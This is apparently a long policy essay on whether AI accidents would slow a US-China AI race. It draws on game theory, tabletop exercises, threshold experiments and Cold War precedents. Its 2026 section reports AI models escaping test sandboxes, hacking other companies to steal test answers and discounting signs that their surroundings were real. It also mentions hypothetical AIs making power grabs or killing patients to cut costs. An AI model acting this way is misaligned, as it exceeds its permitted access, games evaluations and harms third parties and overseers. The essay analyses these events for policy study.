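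Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams playing China took safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States. But the players were mostly from Europe and the United States, so this is evidence about how Westerners imagine China.

The players' refusal to delay deployment is harder to dismiss, because many of them worked on AI risks or were training to do so, which should have made them more cautious than most people. But they may have been acting out how they think a reckless company would behave.

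### Officials in a simulated crisis

RAND runs shorter exercises, in which participants spend two hours advising an imaginary government. Rich Girven says RAND had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios by late 2025, and that the aim is to prepare people rather than predict events. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the total has since reached the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions with a simulated US National Security Council. Participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed the threshold to AGI and asked for government support.

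Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to trade some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. People who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

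The same news therefore led people to different policies, depending on how they weighed the prize against the danger. The ratio in Roussel and colleagues' model represents the same comparison. But participants in the scenario knew from the outset that China had a crash programme, whereas real officials would first have to work out whether China was racing at all.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to launch cyberattacks on a huge scale. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download.

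The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis instead of responding to them. They had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was and had to rely on its developer. Acting against that developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. They wanted help from other countries, but found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. One of their main requests was for thresholds, agreed in advance, for when an AI incident becomes an emergency.

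### When people know where the line is

Economists have studied how groups respond to a dangerous threshold, usually with climate change in mind. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could give up to 20 poker chips to a common pool. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each member, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15.

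Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. Half of the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per person. The other half knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 and that a spinning wheel would determine it after everyone had contributed.

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the disaster. The other two failed because one member of each gave far less than promised. Among the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 gave so little that disaster was certain. The other four still faced at least an 80% chance of it, and the wheel spin resulted in disaster for all four. The 20 groups that didn't know the threshold gave about 79 chips on average, although they had proposed higher targets than the groups that knew it.

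Uncertainty about the size of the disaster did not have the same effect as uncertainty about where it would start. In half of the groups on each side, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and this made no significant difference to what the students gave.

### Why an unknown line brings back the dilemma

When ten students each plan to give 15 chips and the threshold is exactly 150, every chip is needed. A student who holds back one chip saves 95 cents (the euro it costs minus the 5 cents it would have returned) and loses €15. Nobody gains by cheating if the others keep their word, so the group is playing a version of the assurance game.

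If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group is safe only if everyone gives all 20 chips. Keeping one back now adds just one percentage point to the risk of disaster, which costs the student 15 cents on average and still saves 95 cents. The chip is worth €2 to the group because all ten members benefit from it. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each student gains by keeping a chip back but all ten would be better off if nobody did.

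The switch happens when the range of possible thresholds becomes wider than the loss from a disaster divided by the saving from one chip. Here that is 15/0.95, or about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ten groups at each of five levels of uncertainty. (The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match the 2012 figures exactly, so the two papers probably share those groups.)

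| Threshold | Average loss from keeping back one chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Keeping a chip saves 95 cents in every row, so the theory predicts cooperation only in the first two. In the second row, six groups weren't certain to avoid disaster, but each had at least a 30% chance. In the third row, every group failed. Honesty declined along with cooperation, because students who expect others to break their pledges have little reason to keep their own.

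A worse disaster should make people tolerate more uncertainty. By the same formula, a loss of €95 would be enough to sustain cooperation even with the widest range. These experiments don't test that prediction, because the average loss was €15 in all of them.

The same switch can happen in a race between two countries. Suppose one more advance in AI is worth 1 to the country that makes it, and each country loses 75 in a disaster, whoever causes it. In the first row below, both countries know that the next advance will cause the disaster. In the second, each of the next 100 advances is equally likely to be the one that causes it.

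| What the countries know | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next advance causes disaster | −74 | 0 | −74 | −75 | Assurance game |
| One of the next 100 will | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the second row, an advance carries a 1% risk, from which each country loses 0.75 on average. The country that makes the advance still has a net gain of 0.25, while its rival loses 0.75. Each country therefore does better by taking one more step, even though both know that a disaster is coming if they carry on.

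### A line that nobody can see

AI is closer to the second row. Nobody knows at what level of capability AI would escape human control, and there is no agreed scale for measuring the capability of today's systems. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can hold back at the safety threshold partly because they know exactly where it is. Real companies and governments can always argue, usually correctly, that the next model is probably still safe.

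Even the students who faced the widest range knew the odds, which gave them an advantage over governments. In another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, all groups succeeded when they knew the threshold, and groups did worst when they knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities. The danger from AI may also rise gradually, with no threshold, which would leave rivals no obvious point at which to agree to stop.

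Learning more as the game goes on might help players. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) gave 240 people at an Australian university $40 each and put them in groups of six. Over ten rounds, each person could pay up to $4 a round into a common fund. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money.

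Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others began with a range of $0 to $240, and in round six some of them received an unexpected warning that narrowed it.

| What groups knew about the threshold | Groups that raised at least $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | 70% |

The vague warning made little difference. After the precise one, groups gave significantly more than those that received no warning, so recovery from a bad start seems possible. The rise from 30% to 70% isn't statistically significant by itself, since there were only ten groups of each kind. If the pattern holds for AI, a warning that shows only that AI is dangerous will encourage less restraint than one that shows which capability to stop at.

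These experiments are very different from a contest between Washington and Beijing. The players were mostly students, playing for sums from a few pounds to about €30. Players in the threshold games gained nothing by getting ahead of others, and those in the £2 race couldn't harm a rival through an accident. None of the experiments varied the size of the prize, so they can't test the forecast that a growing prize makes a race harder to stop.

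The threshold results are still the strongest evidence here, because cooperation broke down where Barrett and Dannenberg predicted it would. A government has far more to lose than a student, but it faces the same temptation if one more step seems unlikely to cause the disaster. Even with a precise warning, only 20% of the Australian groups raised the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although it would have cost each person just $22 of their $40.

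## How a major AI accident could change the game

In the Australian experiment, the researchers warned the groups, but a warning about AI is more likely to come from an accident. An AI accident or near miss is usually called a warning shot if it falls short of catastrophe but is vivid enough to change beliefs about the danger.

Some people expect a major AI accident to persuade governments to regulate AI, which argument has so far failed to do. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the head of one AI company told him privately that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would be the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. According to Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, this executive doesn't expect governments to step in without such a disaster.

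### Why an accident might lead to restraint

Governments find it hard to act on forecasts. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that a visible failure makes acting easier, because governments can respond to something that has happened instead of something that might. Measures that now look politically impossible, such as a pause or compulsory oversight, could then be seriously considered. The post quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has said that much stronger action will depend on better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail about it to write rules. An accident could provide both the evidence and the detail.

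News of a major accident also reaches all the rivals at once. If American scientists privately convince Washington that AI is dangerous, Beijing may not hear of it, or may not believe the evidence. A disaster reported widely in both countries can change what each government believes and show each that the other is alarmed too. Abraham and colleagues thought restraint would require this kind of common knowledge.

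In "The Corked Bottle", one of eight futures RAND described in 2025, a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development. Nuclear history is a partial precedent. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* points out that effective nuclear treaties came only after the near miss of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

*Preparing for a warning shot* gives reasons to think that AI might seem dangerous while it can still be stopped, contrary to what early writers on AI risk often assumed. Companies retrain and replace their models frequently, so a model with aims of its own might make a clumsy bid for power before the next round of training changed it. Models also have uneven abilities, so one that is excellent at hacking could still overestimate its chances of getting away with it.

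### Why it might fail or backfire

Tan thinks an accident would do little by itself to slow the race. His examples are a trading system that sets off a global financial crash, a power-grid system that cuts off hospitals to balance the load, and terrorists who use a freely available model to make a new pathogen. Any of these might persuade rivals that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. But in his model, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the choice between leading and following, and the winner still takes everything. He expects an accident to slow the race only if it is bad enough to make governments impose liability or share the prize.

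However, an accident is at least as likely to change beliefs about how probable a catastrophe is, and that probability doesn't cancel out of Tan's formula. In the earlier example, where the investment is 1 and the follower gets nothing, players deploy once AGI is worth more than 1 divided by the chance that it is safe. If an accident lowers their estimate of that chance from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold rises from 2 to 4.

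This wouldn't stop players who think AGI is worth 6, because they would keep deploying until they put the chance of safety below about 17%. But if both players can also wait, even a modest change helps. With AGI worth 6 and the harm from a catastrophe set at 10, lowering the chance of safety from 50% to 40% reduces the confidence each player needs in its rival from 25% to 13%.

Tan also predicts that an accident will speed up the race if players think they are safer than their rivals, because the accident would raise the saviour premium. In the earlier example of that premium, if a player's estimate of the catastrophe cost rose from 5 to 10, its deployment threshold would fall from 1 to 0.

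Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worry that people would draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI capable of taking over wouldn't bungle the attempt and give people a second chance, so a survivable disaster would come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies might say they had to hurry to build AI that could defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, companies might say a smarter AI would have seen through the trick. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) used the world's response to COVID-19 to argue that governments wouldn't react adequately.

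There may also be no clear signal to respond to. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, points out that near misses rarely make the headlines. If AI's harms become more likely over time but not larger, a run of near misses could go unnoticed before a disaster. Good safeguards could also remove early warnings by stopping all the amateurs, so that the first attackers to get through are well-resourced groups able to do enormous damage. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* warns that people may instead get used to AI-assisted cyberattacks if each is only slightly worse than the last.

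### Four accidents in the worked example

In the opening example, each side loses 10 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 0.05 if one side races and 0.20 if both do. That makes it a game of chicken. The table shows how four reactions to an accident would change the game. The chance of disaster when both sides race stays at 0.20 in all four cases.

| Reaction to the accident | US payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Chinese payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Result |
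|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 3.5, 3, 0, 0.5 | 3.5, 3, 0, 0.5 | Chicken |
| Both raise a lone racer's risk to 0.15 | 2.5, 3, 0, −0.5 | 2.5, 3, 0, −0.5 | Assurance game |
| Only the United States does | 2.5, 3, 0, −0.5 | 3.5, 3, 0, 0.5 | No stable pair of choices |
| Both do, but the lone winner's prize rises from 4 to 5 | 3.5, 3, 0, −0.5 | 3.5, 3, 0, −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The United States blames Chinese carelessness | 3.5, 3, 0, −0.5 | 3.5, 3, 0, 0.5 | The United States races and China gives way |

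The first reaction is the turn to restraint that optimists expect, although a mutual race remains an equilibrium too.

If only the United States draws that conclusion, no pair of fixed choices is stable. Suppose both sides start by holding back. China gains by racing, which gives it 3.5 instead of 3. The United States then races too, because it gets 0 from a mutual race but −0.5 if China races alone. China now does better to stop, which gives it 0.5 instead of 0. With China holding back, the United States also stops, because 3 is better than 2.5, and the cycle starts again. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random and races half the time, so both race at the same time in a quarter of cases.

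It matters that an accident is public because if both governments have learned the same lesson but neither knows that the other has, they are in the "perceptual dilemma" that Plous described.

In the third reaction, the accident frightens both sides, but they also learn from it how powerful AI has become. The larger prize raises the value of racing alone back to 3.5, above the 3 from mutual restraint, and both race. An increase of just over 0.5 in the prize would have been enough. Before the accident, each side would at least have given way to a rival that was certain to race, so the accident has made a mutual race more likely even though both sides now fear it. To undo this, the accident would also have to raise their estimate of the loss from 10 to more than about 13.

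The last row assumes that one side is blamed for the accident. Suppose it happens in a Chinese laboratory and Washington blames carelessness. Washington now puts the risk at 0.15 if China races alone, but still at only 0.05 if America does. Racing becomes America's best choice whatever China does, for the same reason that Tan's players want to keep a less careful rival from going first.

If the accident doesn't change China's views, China gives way, but if Beijing blames American recklessness in return, both sides race. Both also race if China decides that any country racing alone is dangerous, because joining a race already under way then adds little risk.

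### What decides the outcome

These cases suggest six things to look for in a major AI accident: who caused it, whether rivals agree on the cause, whether the problem looks fixable, how much AI capability the accident reveals, how close transformative AI seems, and whether a plan is ready.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how strongly blame affected 50 participants in four RAND exercises. About a third of the participants were current or former US officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it.

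Participants said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They considered these responses incompatible.

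It is encouraging that the same disaster could make China either an enemy or a partner, depending on who or what caused it. But the participants wanted China's help to contain an emergency, and giving that help doesn't require either country to slow its own AI development. The exercises also had no Chinese team that could agree or refuse to help.

Governments may agree that AI has become more dangerous but disagree about why. If they blame the technology, they raise their estimate of a lone racer's risk and end up in the assurance game. If they blame competitive haste, they raise their estimate of the risk from a mutual race. Increasing that estimate from 0.20 to 0.30 lowers P from 0 to −1, and they end up playing chicken. If one government blames the technology and the other blames haste, they return to the circle.

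Finding the cause may also take too long. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* imagines that an AI running intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients because it decides this will minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest.

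If an attacker used AI to help cause a pandemic, there might be no evidence of the AI's role. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that the AI company may not have kept the relevant conversations, and that the attacker could have divided the work among several accounts and models.

People can agree on what caused an accident and still think the problem is easy to fix. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, says that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because some people will see only a minor bug where others see a warning. In the worked example, the two sides are in an assurance game only if a lone racer's risk is above 0.10. If a patch convinces both sides that the risk has dropped from 0.15 to 0.08, they return to a game of chicken, even if the patch doesn't work.

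One reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* thinks accidents are valuable mainly because engineers can study them, as they study plane crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies can do this yet. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable fault. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Such a fix could reduce people's sense of danger more than it reduces the danger itself.

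An accident that reveals a powerful capability can slow an AI race or speed it up. According to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a persuasive warning would come from an AI that shows impressive technical ability and is clearly working against its makers. But impressive ability also gives people more reason to race. The outcome probably depends on whether people think they could control that ability. A model that escapes through brilliant hacking suggests that whoever builds the next one may lose control of it too. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the contrasting example of AI-written software that lets one drone beat ten others, which armies might see as a reason to invest. An event can speed up a race without doing any damage. *Warning shots*, an essay about institutions and shocks, notes that the annual budget of America's National Science Foundation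 had tripled by 1959, two years after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

The trust each side needs depends on how close the finish seems. In the assurance game that follows the first reaction, a side holds back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. If the finish is so close that a side left behind could never catch up, S might fall by another point, which would raise the required confidence to 75%. If the finish is far enough away that a side can resume racing when it catches its rival cheating, S moves closer to P. With S at −0.1, the required confidence falls to 17%.

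In exercises run by Predd and colleagues, participants' advice similarly depended on how much time they thought they had to act. But the accidents that leave the most time may also be the least frightening. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

A plan matters even after the most favourable reaction. Suppose that before the accident the United States was racing and China was holding back. Once both see a lone racer as dangerous, both want to change course. The United States would rather stop than race alone (a payoff of 3 instead of 2.5), and China would rather race than be the only one holding back (0 instead of −0.5). Whichever country moves first removes the other's reason to move, so both hold back if the United States stops first, and both race if China starts first. If they move at the same time, they swap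 places. An agreement drafted in advance could settle who moves first.

Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercises wanted a detailed plan before the crisis and said the United States didn't have one. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks as proof that officials with a plan can use a shock to carry it out, since the attacks had little to do with Iraq. But having a plan ready also helps people who want to speed up AI development. A ministry could present a proposal for a national AI project the morning after an accident as easily as another ministry could present a draft treaty.

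Leicht adds that the first big shock probably matters most, because politicians then take positions that they find hard to abandon. If that shock is a stock market panic caused by a deepfake, governments may pass laws about fake videos and give less attention to a more serious accident later.

### The danger of waiting for an accident

Some people who expect a warning shot also hope for one. *Warning shots*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, calls this hope "grim", and *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* calls it callous. It could also be dangerous, because people who think a small disaster would be useful have less reason to prevent one, and nobody can guarantee that it would stay small.

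Waiting for a major accident to prompt cooperation works only if several things happen. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an accident happens in time, a 70% chance that rivals then agree AI caused it, and a 50% chance that they then respond with restraint. The chance of all three is 21%. The race also continues in the meantime. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms refuse to pause once they are too far past the safety threshold, so if the warning comes late, rivals might be unwilling to stop for as long as safety requires.

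The Real AI's post argues that politicians don't need a warning shot to take AI seriously, because AI threatens their own lives. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. The comparison is awkward for supporters of restraint, because governments that understood the bomb's power hurried to build it. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but couldn't agree on the details. One reader of the post objects that most people change their minds for emotional reasons, and suggests that vivid fictional scenarios might persuade them as a real disaster would.

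Preparing people for a major AI accident could help whether or not one happens. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that people will recognise a warning only if someone has already explained the danger to them, and that the explanation alone may persuade some of them.

*Preparing for a warning shot* suggests that people decide in advance how to respond to an accident, before panic and self-interest take over. This could make blame less dangerous, since a government that had promised to slow down after any serious accident would find it harder to use a rival's accident as a reason to speed up. But such a promise would give people a motive to declare an accident serious. The post acknowledges that researchers who think the risk is very high may be tempted to exaggerate ambiguous evidence. A government that slowed down for a false alarm might ignore the next alarm.

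## What accidents and near misses have done to rivalry

The best-known cases of rivals living through frightening accidents come from the Cold War. Governments often responded by agreeing to warn each other about future accidents, but they much more rarely agreed to compete less intensely. Five famous cases can't establish a rule, because other things were always happening at the same time, but they show what an accident can change and how long the change can take.

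### Fallout, a satellite and a missile crisis

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium in the fuel would behave. Fallout drifted over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. A month after the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to all nuclear testing.

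The arms race carried on. The United States completed its series of tests that spring, the Soviet Union tested its own two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, and Britain followed in 1957. All three countries stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. They did not sign a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water until August 1963, more than nine years after Castle Bravo.

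The treaty dealt with the fallout that had frightened people but left both sides free to improve their weapons through underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on inspections. The United States carried out about twice as many tests after signing as before. Castle Bravo therefore helped remove one harm the race did to everyone, but both sides still had as much to gain from better weapons.

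The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. It harmed nobody, but Americans realised that a rocket able to reach orbit could also carry a warhead to their cities. Within a year the United States had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. Long-range missiles had been a top American priority since 1955, so Sputnik sped up a race that was already under way.

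It also fed a false belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had persuaded American intelligence that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. By then it had built factories and made promises because of the earlier fear.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and slow communication made it worse. Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's most important messages. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline, and a partial nuclear test ban followed in August. Negotiators had been working on a ban since 1958, but the crisis probably made both leaders more eager to finish it.

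The crisis taught Kennedy and Khrushchev that nuclear war was a real danger, but it also gave Soviet leaders a reason to race, because they had backed down while they had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States. By 1970 they had more land-based ones than the United States, though they had planned some of this expansion before the crisis. The first limits on such missiles came in 1972, almost ten years after the crisis.

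### Two disasters that Moscow tried to hide

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so an honest explanation would have exposed a secret and illegal programme. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government publicly raised its suspicions in March 1980, but the military's role wasn't admitted until 1992, when the Russian government acknowledged it after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

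The secret programme grew during the 1980s. In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to exchange information about laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but they still had no inspections. Sverdlovsk shows that an accident does little for cooperation when only one side knows what happened. The people who best understood the danger were running the programme, and they had a great deal to lose by telling the truth.

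Moscow also said nothing at first about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on April 26, 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation, and the Soviet government had to admit the accident. On September 26, governments adopted two conventions, one requiring countries to notify each other of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders and the other on emergency assistance. The notification convention leaves reports of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary.

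The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in December 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, said that Chernobyl had sharpened his fear of nuclear war. But he had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986, three months before the accident, and talks about the missiles had begun in 1981. Chernobyl may have made him more determined, but it didn't change the direction of his policy.

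| Event | Rules on accidents and shared harm | The competition itself |
|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | A ban on most above-ground tests after nine years | Testing moved underground |
| Sputnik, 1957 | None | The United States sped up |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | A hotline agreement after eight months | A Soviet build-up, then limits on missiles in 1972 |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Exchanges of information from 1986, without inspections | The secret Soviet programme grew |
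| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance after five months | Missile cuts in 1987, from talks that had begun earlier |

The hotline and the notification convention took only months because neither side had to give up anything it was competing for. Agreements that limited weapons took years and needed leaders who already wanted them.

### The break-ins of 2026

The AI warnings of 2026, like the alarm over Sputnik, began with a demonstration of capability. On April 7, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, this pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper.

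The first major incident became public on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into other companies' systems. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. As at Chernobyl, outsiders noticed first. One of the victims, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

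Other companies found similar problems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also blamed the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta confirmed a similar break-in, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). So did Google, according to *The Indian Express*'s *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

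Nobody died in any of these incidents, so they were much milder than the Cold War disasters, but in other ways they were better suited to changing minds. The companies identified the cause and published it, so Washington and Beijing could learn of the danger at the same time. Four competing developers also had the same kind of failure within a few months, which made it hard to blame one careless company.

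### What the companies did

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause but were worried about where the technology was going.

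The break-ins probably led more people to sign the letter, but the idea behind it was older. On June 4, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause, warning that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Nolan that the letter's supporters felt a general unease with many causes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording, so the letter was partly a statement of company policy.

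OpenAI's pauses are the clearest effect of the incidents. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training, and OpenAI cut off its researchers' access to the unreleased model involved. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). The 11-day halt began on September 20, after another research model accessed the internet.

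A company that pauses loses some of its lead. Asia Society put the American lead over China at two to three months, so if each day of the September pause set OpenAI back a full day, it gave up about 12% to 18% of that lead. It risked more against American competitors, which are closer behind. OpenAI accepted this risk without any promise that others would stop too.

That sounds like the harmony game, where restraint is best whatever the rival does, but OpenAI had reasons of its own to stop. A company whose AI models break into other businesses faces lawsuits, angry customers and possible regulation. The loss fell mainly on the company that caused it, unlike the shared catastrophe in Tan's model and the other models of an AI race. OpenAI could also fix the immediate problem by keeping its models off the internet, and it resumed training once it had done so. A danger with no such fix would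 require a much longer pause, which a company might not accept unless its rivals paused too.

OpenAI had also promised in its safety policy that if a model reached a risk level the company called "critical", it would pause development until it had better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the July break-in might have reached that level, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether it had. A promise to stop after a serious incident is weaker when the company that made it also judges how serious the incident was.

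In September, Amodei published an essay, "We must pace the frontier", and announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic. Altman also scaled back development that month and wrote that competitive pressure didn't justify recklessness, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei's essay followed several incidents at Anthropic and came in the same month that an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest over safety, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

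Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which would create "significant national security risk". His position fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma. He seems willing to go slowly while he has a lead and would prefer that everyone did, but he doesn't think restraint by American companies can last if Chinese companies keep racing.

### The summit and the incident channel

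The two governments had already agreed to talk about AI before any of the break-ins became public. President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, and on May 19 China's foreign ministry confirmed that he and President Xi had agreed on a dialogue between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The previous official talks had been in May 2024 (aisafetychina, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). As late as July 11, ten days before OpenAI's disclosure, former American officials were describing the benefits of the renewed talks to Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Their reasoning was competitive, since they thought the talks could give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities.

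Worries about hacking were already part of the argument. Shortly before the May summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that American models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon do the same. But the official aim was narrower. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted shared practices that would keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors" (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). During the summit, he told CNBC that the two countries could have these talks because the United States was ahead (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026).

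Brookings had complained that the AI agreement in May got little attention, but by September the subject had become more urgent. On September 14, Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting. Six days later, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the proposal covered incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the two sides kept American chip export controls out of the discussion.

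On September 25, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's statement was nearly identical, but it called the technology AI where the American version used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

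The break-ins probably led to the incident channel, though not to the dialogue. In May, officials had talked about criminals and terrorists getting hold of models. Bessent later wanted the two sides to reach an understanding about risks such as AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), and the summer had made that danger vivid.

The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The agreement also left out details the channel would need to be useful. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

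The Chinese side expected to settle such questions in November. A negotiator told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that there had been too little time in September. The account's article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists what remained: what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, how quickly a country must report an incident, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't. The last question matters most because, as Sverdlovsk shows, a country with something to hide will want to stay silent when its rival most needs to know.

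### Whether the November round took place

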